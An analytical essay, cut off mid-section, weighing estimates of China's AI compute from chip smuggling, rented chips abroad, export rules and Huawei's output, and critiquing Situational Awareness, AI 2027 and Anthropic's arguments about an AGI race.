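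Epoch combined two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe left legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that total. American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

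Epoch discounted the total for these doubts, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25% based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e reached China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 600,000. At 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be less than 200,000.

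The other method starts with sellers of the chips inside China, where the trade is legal and sellers have to advertise. Reporters found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

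Epoch then took a weighted average of the two. It acknowledges that averaging estimates of this kind raises the median and narrows the interval, so the final range implies more certainty than the evidence supports.

Other estimates are similar but share some of the same assumptions. In a CNAS (2025) working paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch based its model of Chinese sellers on their model. Aqib Zakaria extended Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e.

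Customs records provide a more independent check on Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This one route would account for a substantial part of Epoch's estimate, although two countries' customs records can differ for innocent reasons.

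Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, slightly faster than compute grew worldwide. *AI 2027* does not seem to have overestimated smuggling, so its high figure for China's share probably has another cause.

A fall in legal imports is one possible explanation. Before Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had bought the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in H20s, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export rules. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then limited imports.

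### Memory and machines

China had time to stockpile HBM before the export controls on it took effect in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 510,000, or a third, would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Another 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 750,000 would use slower memory that is easier to make.

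This leak should shrink as the stockpile runs out, even if enforcement does not improve. Machines are a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic wants policymakers to close gaps in the rules on DUV machines and on servicing the ones that Chinese factories already own. China's main chipmakers hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report that Chan cites. They would need many more machines, and Chinese toolmakers cannot yet supply all of them.

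### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the controls without smuggling chips, by renting computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls at the US Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because no hardware, software or technology passed to the customer. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include chips used this way.

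Rented chips may be as important as the chips that China acquires. Grunewald expected Chinese companies to buy, make or smuggle the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. He also noted that a single cluster in South-East Asia, which Oracle runs for ByteDance, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s that summer. If so, that one rented site would provide almost four-fifths as much compute as all the chips Chinese companies were expected to acquire that year.

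BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice in mid-November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work.

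The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. This might help it serve customers but would be of little use for training.

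Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Counting from 19 November, when the rule took effect, they have until 17 February 2027. It is too early to know how many will apply, how many licences BIS will grant, or how much Chinese training will stop.

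The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed that bill. BIS also described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm reads as a sign of division within the government. A later administration or a court could therefore reopen the largest loophole fairly quickly.

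### The H200 and the position in December 2026

While Washington was moving towards tighter rules on rented chips, it had loosened the rules on chips sold directly. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales for use in the United States, and the American government would collect 25% through a tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

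Grunewald forecast that, because of this decision, legal H200s would provide about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026, and Huawei's Chinese-made chips about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascend chips with processors made illegally abroad. If one B300 equals two and a half H100s, a ratio that fits Blablová and Rahman's specifications, his forecast amounts to about 480,000 H100 equivalents from H200s and 200,000 from Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

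The H200s were slow to reach China. On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them, but none had shipped (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, testified that there had been "minimal exports" (Benzinga, *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*).

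Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reported. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, those sales would amount to about 96,000 chips, a fifth of the number Grunewald's forecast implies for the year.

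Nvidia could supply the chips, as Grunewald expected, but his forecast failed mainly because Beijing did not let them in. According to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to square with Nvidia's sales, since that many chips would cost about $15 billion at the same assumed price. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales to China in that quarter, or the report may be wrong. If the report is right, Beijing could approve the delivery and add almost as much compute as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

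Huawei seems to have done much better than Grunewald expected. Epoch's estimate of 880,000 H100 equivalents for 2026 is more than four times what his forecast implies. China's new compute this year therefore appears to come mostly from Huawei and rented chips, with far less from legal imports.

At the start of December 2026, the American rules are stricter than when Anthropic published its scenarios in May. The government has addressed offshore computing, at least on paper, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. Nvidia is still not allowed to sell China its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. But its announcement did not cancel the January licensing policy, which was a separate decision, and the rule about data centres does little to fix the gaps in equipment servicing that worry Anthropic. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard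 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

These events also suggest that the lead depends partly on Chinese policy, which complicates Anthropic's view that American policymakers decide it. Washington allowed large chip exports to China in 2026, but Beijing blocked most of them. In the short term, that left China with less compute than American policy permitted.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

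A common objection is that export controls gain time now but create a stronger competitor later. Chan argues a version of this, though he agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese AI and supports keeping them on the most advanced chips and machines. He thinks they also turned China's chip policy into an urgent national programme. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and blocked sales of EUV machines, and the controls of 2022 and 2023 added to the pressure. Chinese leaders then prioritised building every part of the supply chain at home. Chinese laboratories also began to work closely with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, whose software improves when more people use it.

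Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national fund for the chip industry years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite the money. This answers the view that China would have been content to buy American chips forever, but it does not fully answer Chan, who argues that the controls sped up an existing programme. He dates China's efforts back to the founding of its main chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and mentions a 2014 official plan to lead the industry by 2030.

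McGuire offers a better reply in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he is defending measures that his colleagues designed. He accepts that China is very good at replacing foreign suppliers but argues that advanced chips are the hardest case because China cannot buy the machines that make them.

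He also cites Huawei's history. In 2019 the company designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it took years to produce another AI chip, and that chip was much worse. Better design and stronger motivation did not make up for the lack of chipmaking machines.

China's eventual dominance in solar panels and electric cars is a weaker precedent for AI chips than it seems. Western carmakers were slow to invest in electric cars, whereas Nvidia and TSMC are spending heavily and improving every year.

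Market share can make Chinese progress look faster than it is. Chan reports that domestic companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% of the market before 2023. The domestic share rises when foreign chips are hard to get, even if local factories produce no more than before.

Revenue gives a better idea of the pace, and Huawei's is growing quickly but more slowly than Nvidia's. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). CBS News reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled over the year to October, from $57 billion to almost $116 billion.

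The H200 episode suggests that China would not slow its work on domestic chips if the United States sold it more chips. When Washington offered a chip far better than anything Huawei could make in quantity, Beijing restricted imports and encouraged companies to buy Chinese products. Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case Chan is right about the past. But removing the controls now would not undo that lesson, and it would give Chinese laboratories more compute whenever Beijing chose to accept it.

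The objection that controls speed up China's own chip industry is strongest for equipment and for a late arrival of AGI. If AGI arrives by 2028, a Chinese EUV machine that enters mass production in 2033 will come too late to affect who builds AGI first. If AGI arrives in 2035, the effect of the controls depends on whether they brought that machine forward by more years than they kept Chinese factories waiting for EUV. The size of the acceleration is unknown, because nobody can observe how quickly China would have developed its own lithography machines if ASML had been free to sell it EUV.

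## What is China expected to do about being behind?

China could try to make up for having far fewer chips than the US by building data centres faster, pooling the chips it has, stealing or imitating American models, or selling cheaper models. It could also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips. The documents differ on which of these would work, and most assume that Beijing wants AGI badly enough to try.

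### Outbuilding the United States

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says China's path to competing is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Outbuilding the US depends on electricity. He expects a trillion-dollar training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and he thinks finding the power and building the site will be harder than getting the chips. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American capacity hardly grew, and new projects could spend a decade in environmental review and permitting. He therefore finds it plausible that China will build the largest clusters.

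The AI Futures Project answers that the need for energy is "downstream" of the need for chips. Spare power helps a country only if it has chips to use it. A rough calculation supports this for the rest of the decade. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), OpenBrain's data centres run 2.5 million H100e on 2 GW, or 0.8 kilowatts each. If Chinese hardware needs about two and a half times as much power for the same compute, each Chinese H100e takes 2 kilowatts. The table applies these rates to Epoch AI's production estimates.

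| Chips | Compute (H100e) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 million | about 1.8 GW |
| Huawei's output in 2030, on optimistic assumptions | 12–18 million | 24–36 GW |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | about 18 GW |

China will run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity. The United States has more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity, so Aschenbrenner's comparison implies that China has been adding over 100 GW a year. Running every chip Huawei makes in 2026 would take less than 2% of one year's added capacity. A 100 GW cluster of Chinese chips would need 50 million H100e, which is three or four years of Huawei's production even at the optimistic rate for 2030.

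A power shortage is more likely to hold back the United States than China, because the United States has more chips to run. If American companies can't connect them all to the grid, some will sit idle, and China will narrow the gap without building anything. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about American power supply than as a forecast of what China could do with its own.

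Evidence since 2024 supports the same conclusion. China builds more new electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. But the largest AI data centre is in Tennessee, and American companies are spending heavily on more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

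### Pooling chips in one project

In *AI 2027*, China begins to centralise its compute in mid-2026. Until then, its leader has favoured manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide training jobs among their data centres. The state also builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for the researchers. A group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, soon uses almost half of China's AI compute.

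From what outsiders could see, Chinese AI in 2026 looked very different from a single centralized project. The Cipher Brief describes fierce competition among companies with little in common. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed and competes for Chinese consumers, MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Zhipu earns most of its revenue from installing AI for businesses. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud. These companies would have to give up much of their business to put half the country's compute into one project.

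China's reliance on chips rented abroad is another obstacle to pooling. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly use chips in South-East Asia, but other companies own them, so Beijing can't move them to Tianwan. It could order the two firms to share their results, but the hardware would remain within reach of American regulators.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, China is mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and companies together under a "new national system". The evidence includes the government's AI+ plan from August 2025, which ties advanced models to industrial upgrading and sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Such a plan can direct companies towards shared goals while leaving each with its own chips, so it is weak evidence for the centralisation that *AI 2027* predicts.

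A secret project is harder to rule out. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* mentions speculation that China is hiding something like the Manhattan Project, and attributes that speculation to outsiders filling gaps in their knowledge. A small secret effort is possible, but one on the scale described in *AI 2027* would take half of China's AI compute away from companies whose customers would notice.

### Stealing algorithms and weights

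Aschenbrenner thinks theft could cancel the American lead, which he attributes mostly to better algorithms. He argues that training a leading model takes two kinds of knowledge. The first is the practical skill of running a huge training job, which Chinese laboratories already have. The second is the recipe, including the model's architecture and the right scaling laws (rules that predict how performance improves with more compute and data). He writes that someone could explain the recipe in a one-hour call. He therefore rejects the view that stolen secrets would be useless without the tacit knowledge of the researchers who discovered them.

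He worries even more about the theft of model weights. If China stole an AI system that could do AI research, it could use the system to develop a successor. China might then reach superintelligence first, and with fewer precautions than the American government would take.

In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithms and weights but never quite catches up. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that in early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 model makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and that a thief would gain nearly the same increase. At that point OpenBrain can block only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. It is working on defences against major criminal gangs and insiders, and has barely begun to prepare for attacks by states.

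China stays behind because a stolen model does not come with chips. The thief needs compute to run copies of the model and to test the ideas they produce. Suppose two projects are level on the day of a theft, but the thief has half as much compute and so makes progress half as fast. After six months, the thief has made as much progress as the leader made in three. Real progress probably doesn't fall in exact proportion to compute, so the gap might grow more slowly. Another theft would close the gap, but it would then open again. Aschenbrenner expects China to have ample compute, in which case the thief would keep up.

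The same example shows why theft could matter even to a country with many more chips. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might have to delay for six months during the intelligence explosion to make its systems safe. If the leader in the example paused after its first six months, the thief would catch up just as the pause ended, so a twofold advantage in compute would allow only one six-month delay.

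In June 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security. He expected China to match American capabilities as a result. That period has passed, and most estimates still put Chinese models behind. In *Red Lines*, CNAS estimated a gap of 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). The Cipher Brief puts it at two or three months. The laboratories may still have leaked their secrets. If the AI Futures Project is right, Chinese companies could know most of the algorithms but lack the compute to use them as well as American companies do.

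### Distilling American models

Anthropic says distillation, along with smuggled and offshore chips, has kept Chinese laboratories close to American ones. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the restrictions that it and its competitors impose and collect answers from American models.

A laboratory that distils a model doesn't obtain its weights, so it still needs some compute to train a model of its own. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would therefore make distillation harder too. But distillation saves the laboratory much of the work of finding out what to teach its model. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that described it as a "back door".

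Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to this part of the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language could harm American AI developers. He also doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books is the right one to complain. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that Chinese laboratories could do as well without distillation. Anthropic doesn't show how much they depend on it either. Its forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead combines the effects of stopping distillation and cutting off American chips without separating them.

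By May 2026, the White House science office had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to help American labs share information about them.

Chinese laboratories also respond to the shortage by using chips more efficiently. Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek has developed a version of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, that needs fewer computing resources, and the Chinese company Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot AI has another design that handles up to a million tokens with far fewer computing resources.

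Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. If a new design doubles what every chip can do, the country with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the other side lacks it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published papers on their designs. Even with the gap unchanged, a Chinese laboratory could benefit a great deal if it wants a model that is good enough for a particular job.

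### Competing on adoption and price

In Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028, China has slightly worse models than the United States but uses them more widely. The government promotes AI throughout the economy, and Huawei and Alibaba offer cheap models from their data centres abroad. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but thinks faster adoption could outweigh a small deficit in intelligence.

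Chinese models are already cheap and popular. The CNAS report that Huxiu published found them up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. The Cipher Brief reports that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants. Downloads overstate use, since one developer may download a model many times without building anything with it. In May, Anthropic said that businesses still used Chinese open models less than the best closed ones, and that Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models to themselves.

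The US hardware lead limits China's release of open-weight models less than it limits training, because users supply the chips that run them. An American firm can run Qwen on Nvidia processors without using any of China's compute. Exporting whole data centres, however, leaves fewer Huawei chips for Chinese companies at home. In Anthropic's scenario, China can export them because it meets its own needs with American chips. Since Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and Washington restricted remote access in November, China has had more reason to keep its own chips.

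Ding disputes the assumption that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy. China has large cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks the US military makes better use of private technology firms. His evidence concerns earlier technologies, and Chinese consumers have taken up chatbots quickly. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, according to The Cipher Brief. But chatbot use is weak evidence of whether factories and hospitals are using AI productively, the kind of adoption Ding has studied.

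### Moving against Taiwan

Aschenbrenner takes the danger to Taiwan most seriously. He notes that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade around 2027, which is also when he expects AGI. He compares the situation to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin, and sees a real chance that the final stage of the race will take place during a world war.

The other documents give Taiwan less attention. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats tension there as a danger to the chip supply. The AI Futures Project places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Its follow-up post doesn't consider an invasion, and one reader asked why, since "all bets would be off" if China attacked. Anthropic mentions Taiwan only as one of the places whose companies built the lead in chips, and neither of its scenarios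 includes a war. Leaving war out is a serious omission from a forecast that depends on American compute continuing to grow.

The chip controls could themselves give China a motive to act against Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if China believed American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. It might do so even if the companies were not actually close.

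An attack that stopped TSMC's production would hurt American supply much more than Chinese supply. Production of new Nvidia chips would almost stop. China would lose the Nvidia chips that it buys, rents and smuggles, which also come from TSMC, but SMIC could continue to make processors for Huawei. The US would lose its advantage of about 25 to 1 in yearly production. China couldn't easily take over TSMC's production, since the factories need parts and servicing from companies in countries that would probably cut them off.

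The chips already installed would keep working, however. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States will have about 30 million H100e at the end of 2026. Even if Huawei's output grew as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case, China would not have a similar stock until about 2030 or 2031. A war might well delay this further by interrupting China's imports of memory and machine parts. An attack would therefore stop the American lead from growing, but China would still need years to catch up.

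Moving against Taiwan would therefore be a poor way to stop an American project that is only months from AGI. It would do more damage if AGI were still five years away and needed many times today's compute. To use this option, China would have to act early, when it had the least reason to believe that AGI was coming. So far, the United States and China have instead moved toward talks. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

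### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

All these predictions become less likely if China's government isn't trying to reach AGI first. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes examines its intentions through four interpretations of what is happening in the country, and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and CNAS adds that it might never do so.

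According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), which expands on Stokes's findings, China has no formally defined national goal of building AGI, although some of its companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main economic programme, mentions exploring ways to develop it. That wording commits the state to very little, but it is a change. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, when Beijing used the same Chinese term in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean AI with many uses. The new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can no longer be read that way.

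China may also be trying to reach AGI by a different route. Stokes points to its investment in robots and other "embodied" AI, which some researchers think could help machines learn how the physical world works. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes efforts in that city to develop general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems. China would have an advantage here, since it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The American lead in chips would still help with training these systems, but it might matter less if experience in factories and streets were harder to get than chips.

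Other analysts doubt that there is a race. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race powerful but misleading, and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Xi Jinping's remarks, quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, emphasise combining AI with industry and upgrading traditional sectors. The Jamestown Foundation disagrees, arguing that Beijing treats breakthroughs in general AI and their spread through the economy as goals that support each other.

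Beijing's decision to keep out most of the H200s Washington had offered is better evidence than any of these statements. Chinese companies wanted the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". A government that expected AGI by 2028 and meant to get there first would have had good reason to accept every chip offered. Beijing acted more like a government whose priority was having its own chip industry in the 2030s.

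Ding criticizes the short timeline that makes a race seem urgent. He points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now speaks of 2028. He jokes that AGI is always two years away. This criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic says it expects transformative AI by 2028, which could still mean 2026 or 2027.

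Ding's stronger objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks of a breakthrough. He has studied the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies and finds that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, affected militaries gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He expects that AI will also require organisations to change how they work. Even a three-person team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand had to spend its Fridays for a time cleaning up poor AI output. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, being a few months behind in 2028 would matter little to Beijing.

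Some uses of AI spread much faster than electricity did. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software improvements spread easily because a company can install a fix without rebuilding a factory. But military hacking is also software, so Ding's historical evidence is a poor guide to it. One of his readers complained more broadly that he barely considers the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Ding mentions it but answers it mainly with the OpenAI example, which shows what a small team found difficult with the models of its day.

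Ding also rejects the choice Anthropic presents between American leadership and a world shaped by authoritarian AI. He notes that the two countries' technologies are already mixed, and that the American company Perplexity has offered its customers Chinese models. He concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give Beijing early access to a model like Mythos if a Chinese company built one, although he finds those rules ambiguous.

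Aschenbrenner argues for planning on a full Chinese effort even if there isn't one yet. He expects the Communist Party to notice the same signs that alarm Washington, such as the automation of programming and soaring AI revenue, and to understand what falling behind would mean for its power. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China's present caution is consistent with his argument, since he predicts a change of mind, but it counts against *AI 2027*, which put that change in the middle of 2026.

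Planning for a race can also help start one. The Cairo Review calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy, driven by each side's fear of what the other will do with AGI. Better security at American laboratories threatens nobody, but a public campaign to reach superintelligence first would give Beijing a reason to begin the effort that Aschenbrenner fears. China would not start far behind, since its companies have stayed within about a year of the best American models without a national project.

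## Why does Situational Awareness call for a national AGI project?

*Situational Awareness* calls for a national AGI project because Aschenbrenner doesn't think private American companies can develop superintelligence safely or keep it from China. He argues that the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that China can compete to build it. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, to leave time for safety work, and thinks no treaty could hold while the race is close. He therefore expects the government to take charge, protect the work from spies and offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning.

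### How much lead is decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military claim is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

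The Gulf War comparison works for a lead of years, but not for a lead of months. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the coalition's lead over Iraq. At the same pace, a two-month lead would equal only 20 months, much less than the coalition had.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. The leader might have vastly superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones, and could use them to hack and disable the rival's forces before building any new weapons. He also thinks a couple of years' lead would defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of missile interceptors.

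These claims are harder to support. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a laboratory with a new superintelligence would still have to turn its designs into equipment. Hacking would avoid that delay, but a government attacking a nuclear power would need to disable almost every submarine and launcher on the first attempt, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The military premise is plausible for a lead of several years but much weaker for a lead of a few months, which Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty assumes would be enough.

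### Cashing in a lead

Winning the race would not help much if the winner lost control of its own AI systems. A country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, by delaying for a few months during the intelligence explosion or by moving compute from capabilities to safety research. He believes a government only two months ahead would be too afraid of China to do either.

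A lead in chips makes it easier to move compute to safety research. If the United States has seven times as much AI compute as China, as Epoch AI's data suggest, American developers could use half of theirs for safety and still have 3.5 times China's total for other work. A project with only twice its rival's compute would have no lead left if it did the same.

But a company can't safely use up its country's lead over China by pausing if a domestic competitor is close behind. Suppose the best American laboratory is two years ahead of China and three months ahead of another American laboratory. If it pauses for six months, its American competitor overtakes it. Aschenbrenner recognises that the laboratories would have to coordinate, and this is one of his better arguments for merging them. A law that made them all pause together would also solve the problem, but he considers regulation too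 slow for a period in which the situation could change every week.

Even a merged project might not use its lead to slow down for safety, because officials who believed that a few months could decide the military balance would have a strong reason not to delay. Aschenbrenner imagines them deciding whether to postpone a training run for three months when safety tests are ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. He admits he isn't confident a government project would handle such decisions competently.

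### A treaty now or a deal later

Aschenbrenner doubts that an AI treaty would hold because he thinks a country could gain too much by cheating. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If both had promised to keep none, a country that secretly built a few would have gained an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like that promise, since a country that broke it with a secret crash programme might get a few months ahead, and then nobody could catch up.

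*Situational Awareness* doesn't address how a chip lead would affect this argument. A crash programme needs a lot of compute, which China lacks, and it would be hard to hide. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI report that all the intelligence, energy and hardware experts they asked said a US superintelligence cluster's energy use would give it away. The same should apply to a Chinese cluster. With more chips, the United States could break a treaty more easily than China could, so the harder problem might be persuading Beijing that Washington would comply.

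Aschenbrenner would rather the United States negotiate once it is clearly going to win. It would then promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China and others would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option. He models this deal on the Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says leading first and then setting the rules is the only path shown to work.

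Nuclear history supports Aschenbrenner's proposed deal less than he suggests. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when only it had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came later and helped keep smaller countries from building nuclear weapons, but the treaty allowed the Soviet Union and China to keep theirs. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States would ask China, its main rival, to give up the most important weapon in the world.

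To accept the deal, China would also have to trust the United States, which could break its promises without fear of the consequences. China might instead sabotage the American project while it still could. Aschenbrenner proposes the deal partly to prevent this, but the United States would offer it only when already close to winning.

### What the project would look like

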